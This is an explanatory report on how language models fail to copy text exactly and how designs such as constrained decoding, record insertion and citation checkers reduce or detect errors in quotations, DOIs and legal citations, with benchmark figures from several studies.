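The tests used three fairly small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B. The table gives their average exact-match scores in per cent, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, for comparison. Fine-tuning here means further training on examples of the same tasks.

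| Method | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Copy the longest match | 0 | 12.4 | 92.9 | 0 | 26.3 |
| Trained span-copying network | 3.3 | 19.5 | 85.0 | 20.4 | 32.1 |
| Allow only tokens that continue the source | 0 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
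| Fine-tuning and CopyGen | 95.3 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 95.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ordinary decoding | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 82.5 |

CopyGen raised the average from 51.9% to 70.3% without changing the model's weights. The improvement came from the corrections to the margins. Without them, CopyGen accepted only tokens the model already preferred, and the average fell to 51.8%. Two older methods that propose source text only to save time left accuracy unchanged, because they accept only what the model would have generated anyway.

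The simpler copying rules did badly on average because they could not identify where the requested text began and ended. But on code, copying the longest match beat CopyGen by ten points. Most of that gap comes from Qwen3-4B, whose score on code rose from 54.2% to only 55.0% with CopyGen, but to 86.5% with longest-match copying.

CopyGen is also fast, because it can accept a long span in one step. It raised the average speed from 59 to 901 tokens per second, though much of that gain came from the random keys. In two widely used, already optimised programs for running models, the speed-up was a little under 6 times on average and only about 1.2 times on code.

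The small networks also need training, and what they learn is partly specific to each kind of document. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on two of the three kinds of real document and tested them on the third, a little over half of the improvement remained, though none remained for Qwen3-8B on contracts.

### What fine-tuning reveals

Fine-tuning alone raised the average by 39 points, about twice as much as CopyGen did. Ministral-8B went from 19.2% to 98.6% on contracts after a single pass through 658 examples. Since this is very little training, the model probably could already copy and learned from the examples which text to include and how to format it.

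DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results support this explanation. It reproduced 99.2% of the random keys exactly but failed on 44% of the contracts. The contract task requires several clauses with their headings in a machine-readable format, and any mistake in choosing or formatting the text counts as a failure.

The published examples show how hard it can be to guess the expected answer. In the contract example, a document number from the foot of a page has ended up in the middle of a sentence, and the model has to include it. In the example from a scientific article, the source has the reference number "[33]" after "respectively", but the expected answer leaves it out. A perfect copy of that source would count as wrong, and a fine-tuned model could learn to omit such numbers.

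The 13.7% score on contracts is therefore poor evidence that models corrupt 86% of the clauses they copy. An exact match requires the model to choose the right text, use the right format and get every character right. Random keys come closest to testing only the last of these.

After fine-tuning, CopyGen still raised exact match on keys from 81.3% to 95.7%, but it added less than one point on each of the other three tasks. Most of the gain on keys came from Qwen3-4B, which went from 56.0% to 90.4%. For a developer who can fine-tune a larger model on the exact task, CopyGen's main remaining benefit is speed.

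### Limits of controlling the choice of tokens

CopyGen cannot protect the beginning of a span. It starts copying only after five tokens match the source, and the model has to write those tokens correctly by itself. An eight-token DOI might be more than half written by then, unless the words before it also match the source. An error in the first few tokens can also prevent the match.

Structured output causes a different problem, because a correct copy may have to differ from its source. The contract task requires JSON, where a line break is written as a backslash and the letter n, and a quotation mark is preceded by a backslash. The method that allowed only tokens from the source could not write these *escaped characters* and got every contract wrong. CopyGen can write them, but each one interrupts the match with the source, so the model probably has to write several more tokens before copying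 resumes. This may be one reason CopyGen still failed on three-quarters of the contracts. It would be simpler to copy the plain text first and have a program add the backslashes afterwards.

All these methods also need access to the model while it is running. A prefix tree has to block tokens at every step, and CopyGen needs the model's hidden states as well as the scores of all possible tokens. Zhang and colleagues could add CopyGen to open models, but they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro without it, using only the developer's online service. People who use a commercial model through such a service generally depend on its developer to offer these controls.

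A setting that most users can change is the *temperature*, which controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the model's first choice more strongly. This helps only if the first choice is right. With two possible tokens, the chance of writing the correct one is:

| Temperature | Correct token leads by 2 points | Correct token trails by 0.4 points |
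|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 36% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 2% |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature prevents sampling errors where the model already ranks the right token first, but makes drift more certain where it ranks a wrong one first. The main CopyGen tests used a temperature of 0, so none of the errors came from random sampling. When Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B without CopyGen changed by less than two points on each of the three kinds of document.

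CopyGen has also had little testing on answers that should mix quotation with fresh wording. Its networks were trained on tasks whose instructions always asked for exact text. The code task also asks for a short explanation, and in a separate test, the text that models wrote freely after a copied answer was the same with or without CopyGen. But a summary often shares five tokens in a row with its source, such as a person's name and job title, and CopyGen might then copy the rest of the sentence when the user wanted a paraphrase. Testing paired requests for a quotation and a summary of the same document would show how often this happens.

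## Retrieving records and inserting them without rewriting

Developers who use a commercial model through an online service usually can't restrict which tokens it generates, but they can reduce how much it has to write. If a database already holds a reference, the model only has to identify the record, and an ordinary program can copy the stored text into the answer.

### One citation in three designs

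Suppose a user asks for the paper in which Watson and Crick proposed the structure of DNA. A search returns two records with the same authors and title, and the program numbers them:

| Number | Year | Volume and first page | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1953 | 171, 737 | 10.1038/171737a0 |
| 2 | 1974 | 248, 765 | 10.1038/248765a0 |

The system can then produce the citation by retyping, pointing or insertion:

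| Design | What the model writes | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Retyping | The whole reference | The model's copy of the record |
| Pointing | "[1]" | A number that links to the stored record |
| Insertion | "[1]" | The stored record, which a program puts in place of the number |

A model that retypes the reference can leave out the page number or combine the year of one record with the DOI of the other. Pointing and insertion prevent both errors, although the model can still give the wrong year in its own sentence next to the citation. In every design, the model can choose the 1974 record by mistake.

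*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a way for academic search tools to insert citations without having the model write them out. The database gives every passage an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier after a claim. Because a model can invent an identifier as easily as a DOI, a program checks that the identifier belongs to a retrieved passage before replacing it with the full citation.

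### A citation server that bypasses the model

In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, from February 2026, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien describes an insertion system called MCP-DBLP. It connects a model to DBLP, a database of more than 6 million computer science publications. A researcher writes a draft with loose citations such as "Devlin paper from 2018", and the system completes them in five steps:

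1. The model turns the loose citation into search terms and calls a search tool.
2. The tool returns matching records, each with a DBLP key.
3. The model picks a record and sends its key to the server, with a short label for use in the manuscript.
4. The server fetches the entry from DBLP, changes only the label and stores the result. If the key is invalid, the server returns an error and the model can try again.
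5. When the list is complete, the server writes all the entries to a file and tells the model only where the file is.

The model still has to copy the key exactly. It sends each key straight after the search because Szeider expects more mistakes if the model has to recall keys from earlier in the conversation.

To test the system, Szeider took 104 papers from DBLP and disguised them as hints such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find each paper using web search alone, using DBLP and retyping the entry, or using DBLP with insertion. The table gives averages over three runs:

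| Result | Web search | DBLP, retyped | DBLP, inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details missing | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Author list cut short | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

The model found the right paper about equally often with retyping and insertion, in 84% and 83% of cases. The retyped entries contained no wrong details, but more than a third lacked something, such as the DOI or page numbers, so in this test insertion made entries more complete but no more correct. Entries produced with web search did contain wrong details. In one, the model changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad", much as GPT-4 had changed "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

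The test favours DBLP because every paper came from it and its entries defined the right answers. An inserted entry could therefore contain a wrong detail only if the model had chosen the wrong paper. With only 104 papers, the test could also have missed an error rate of about 1% in the retyped entries.

The share of wrong papers hardly changed between designs. Szeider blames vague hints such as "Chaki ieee25", which fits several papers, and says that in normal use the model could ask the researcher which one was meant. If the model doesn't ask and picks the wrong paper, insertion produces a perfect entry for that paper, so the mistake can't be detected from the entry alone.

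Topaz and colleagues recommend a similar design for biomedical references, in which retrieval supplies the full record instead of leaving the model to complete it. They recommend this because their models often found a real paper and then invented its coauthors.

### Quotations returned by position

The same approach works for quotations. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, explains that software first divides each document into sentences. While answering, the model marks which sentences support a claim, and the software extracts them from the document. In one example, the source text is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The model writes "the grass is green" in its answer, and the software attaches the first sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20. For PDFs, the software gives page numbers instead of character positions.

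An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* describes the results as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The current version also tells developers who extract data to check that each value has a citation, because the service doesn't guarantee one. These statements are compatible because every citation leads to a real passage, but some claims may have no citation.

Neither statement covers the model's own sentences, where the model retypes any quotation and can get the words wrong. The attached passage is at least a sentence long by default, so a developer who wants shorter quotations has to divide the document differently. With PDFs, the software copies the extracted text, including any extraction errors. For the Canadian inquiry report that the DAISY Consortium studied, the feature could return "COvID-19" as an exact quotation.

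The idea is older than this feature. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with a design called Deterministic Quoting, in which a program copies quotations from the source into the answer. Anthropic's (2025) announcement of its version quoted a client, Endex, as saying that its "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. This is weak evidence because it comes from a product launch and combines two different faults, but the design should prevent many errors of both kinds.

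### Short handles for long identifiers

Many databases identify records by a UUID, a string of 32 hexadecimal digits with hyphens between groups. Bhayani (2026), in *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors*, recommends giving models plain whole numbers instead. He argues that a model asked for a UUID may write a string that looks like one but will usually match nothing in the system.

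Short handles are also more likely to be copied correctly, according to the earlier formula for independent errors. If a UUID takes 20 tokens and each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the model will copy about 98% of UUIDs correctly, compared with 99.9% of one-token numbers. The benefit is probably greatest for small models, which copied random keys much less accurately than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in the CopyGen tests.

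Short handles make errors harder to detect, however. A UUID with a wrong digit almost certainly belongs to no record, so the lookup will fail. If the records are numbered from 1 to 20, a model that writes 8 instead of 7 gets a real record for the wrong paper. A program can reduce this risk by asking the model for both the number and the first author's surname, and rejecting the choice if they do not match.

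### Errors that remain when the text is exact

Insertion removes errors in writing out a record or passage, but not errors in choosing or using it:

| Error | With insertion |
|---|---|
| Wrong character in a DOI or quotation | Removed, unless the stored text contains it |
| Fields from different records | Removed, if the program inserts whole records |
| Missing coauthors or page numbers | Removed, if the record includes them |
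| Wrong record | Remains |
| Quotation out of context | Remains |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Remains |

Legal research tools show how common the remaining errors can be. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three commercial tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in May 2024. They registered the questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. An incomplete answer was a refusal or a correct statement without a citation. The last column below leaves out incomplete answers:

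| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column mostly because so many of its answers were incomplete. Westlaw's tool had more opportunities for error because its answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

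*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes the range of 17% to 33% as the rate of fabricated citations. But the figures also include false statements and misused sources, and most of the published examples involve real cases:

- **Wrong record.** Asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge.
- **Out of context.** Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in the game *Second Life*. The court was describing an announcement by the game's owner.
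- **Unsupported claim.** Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. U.S.* for the opposite of what the court held.

In the *Second Life* case, inserting the court's sentence would have made the quotation exact but would not have corrected the claim about it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) likewise argues that a real citation does not by itself make a legal claim reliable.

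A safeguard can hide the source of an error. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppressed citations to overruled cases after the model had used those cases, which removed the reader's best clue that the rule was out of date.

These tools have changed since 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested research systems instead of commercial products. They tried eight combinations of search method and model on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The best system, which paired GPT-5 with keyword search, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20.1% of its answers on data protection and 8.3% on the civil code. The worst systems,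 which used Llama 3.1 8B, did so in nearly half of their answers.

On data protection, only 1.5% of the best system's claims were faulty, but its average answer contained about 18 claims. If errors were independent, 24% of such answers would contain at least one faulty claim, close to the 20.1% observed. The exact rates are uncertain because some of the counts conflict. For the best system on the civil code, Das and colleagues report that 16.6% of answers contained a contradicted claim, but they report only 8.3% for a broader category that should include all of those answers.

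### Web pages that seem to confirm false references

Retrieval from the open web can also make a false reference look real. Tay investigated a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. The free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, replied that the paper existed and linked as proof to a journal's web page that cited the same false reference. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as false, but its answer varied with the prompt.

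Two of the papers citing this reference are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so a person may have created the reference by confusing two real papers or miscopying a bibliography. However, Tay warns that the citing papers come from poor sources and their dates may be wrong.

To confirm that a work exists, a checker should look for the work itself, or for a record from its publisher or a registry. A citation in someone else's bibliography should not count as evidence. Tay considers OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar safer than Google Scholar because they do not appear to create entries for works known only from citations. They can still link a false reference to a real paper with a similar title.

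### What a check digit can detect

Some errors are detectable without a database. To calculate the last digit of a 13-digit ISBN, multiply the first 12 digits alternately by 1 and 3, add the results, and choose the last digit that brings the total to a multiple of 10. A paperback of Watson's memoir *The Double Helix* has the ISBN 978-0-7432-1630-2. Its first 12 digits give

9 + 3×7 + 8 + 3×0 + 7 + 3×4 + 3 + 3×2 + 1 + 3×6 + 3 + 3×0 = 88

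so the last digit must be 2, for a total of 90.

| Change to the ISBN | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | Passes |
| 1630 becomes 1631 | 93 | Fails |
| 7432 becomes 7423 | 92 | Fails |
| 1630 becomes 6130 | 80 | Passes |

Changing one digit by d changes the total by d or 3d. Neither is a multiple of 10 when d is between 1 and 9, so the check catches any error in a single digit. Swapping two neighbouring digits a and b changes the total by 2(a − b), up to sign, so the check misses the swap when the digits differ by 5, as 1 and 6 do.

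A made-up ISBN with a random last digit passes the check-digit test one time in ten, and the ISBN of a different book always passes. The test is useful for catching copying errors, but it can't show that a number belongs to the cited book.

### Comparing fields and quotations

To check a DOI, a program has to look it up in the registry and compare every field of the record with the reference. Suppose a reference to Watson and Crick's 1953 paper ends with the DOI of the 1974 record. The DOI is real, and the record's title and authors match the reference. Only the year, volume and page differ.

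A citation checker has to remove harmless differences before it compares a citation with a record. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a checker that ignores capitals and punctuation, puts DOIs and page ranges into a standard form, and recognises common abbreviations of journal names. It marks each field as matching, missing or mismatched, and passes unresolved cases to language models. Its possible verdicts are "real", "hallucinated" and "potential". The last covers cases such as a page number that no database lists, so that the checker doesn't treat missing evidence as proof of an error.

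Misra and Udandarao's *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a pilot in which looking up the exact title and first author detected about 65% of false references. Approximate matching raised this to about 75%, but caused some false alarms when different papers had similar titles and authors. The pilot covered only about 200 citations, so these rates are rough.

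To check a quotation, a program can rejoin words split across lines, replace line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and treat curly and straight quotation marks as the same. It can then search the source for the exact words. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the program can search for each part separately and check that the parts appear in the right order.

Removing all punctuation would go too far, since it would make version 1.10 the same as 110. Even a careful match shows only that the words occur in the source, so it would accept the sentence about *Second Life* whether the writer attributed the policy to the company or to the court.

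### How accurate citation checkers are

A checker needs to catch false references without flagging many real ones. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested their own checker, a commercial one called GPTZero, and several general models. One test used 3,586 real references and 2,500 that the researchers had altered or invented. The other used 2,889 correct and 467 false references from real manuscripts. The table below gives the share of false references caught and, as false alarms, the share of real references flagged:

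| Checker | Altered: caught | Altered: false alarms | Manuscripts: caught | Manuscripts: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

False alarms differed between the two tests, although Shi and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly consistent. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in the first test and almost half in the second. The researchers also found that general models did not reliably search for evidence when told to, which may explain some of these differences.

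Even a low rate of false alarms matters when most references are real. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of arXiv references were fabricated. In 10,000 such references, CiteAudit, at its rates on manuscripts, would catch about 37 of the 39 fabrications but also flag about 514 real references, so only one flag in 15 would be a fabrication. More of the flags would be useful in practice, because CiteAudit also detects wrong details in references to real papers. But an editor could not safely reject a paper because of a single flag.

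Li and colleagues report similar accuracy for CiteTracer on 2,450 references, many of which they altered for the test. From bibliography files, it caught 99.8% of the false references and flagged 3.3% of the real ones as false. From PDFs, it caught the same share but flagged 6.8% of the real ones, which also suggests that extraction causes errors. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well on the bibliography files, catching 96.7% and flagging 5.9%. CiteTracer had a larger advantage in recognising uncertain cases, but Li and colleagues designed both it and the test around the same categories.

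CiteTracer also identified 929 of 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected, and marked the other 28 as uncertain. Since that collection contained no real references, it can't show how many real references CiteTracer would wrongly flag at a conference.

Checking legal citations is harder because a checker may have to read the case. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test from 1,300 short legal texts and evaluated checkers on 390 of them. Most of the texts came from court briefs, half of which the researchers had altered. GPT-5, with tools for searching case law and the web, caught 84.4% of the errors, and 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct.

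GPT-5 caught 95.2% of quotations in which the researchers had replaced a word or two with synonyms, 83.2% of misrepresented rulings and 52.8% of wrong page references. The figure for rulings may overstate its skill, because many of those examples came from language models' descriptions of 300 rulings. Of these descriptions, 258 were wrong, so a checker that flagged every one would have done well.

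Some false alarms happened because the case was missing from the free database CourtListener. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that could not be found there, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, often after looking for other evidence. A few flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, since the checkers found more than ten real mistakes by lawyers in the original briefs.

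Page references are difficult because official page numbers are often available only in paid databases. About a fifth of the court opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend wider free access to court records, as in Canada, where the non-profit site CanLII publishes judgments from every court.
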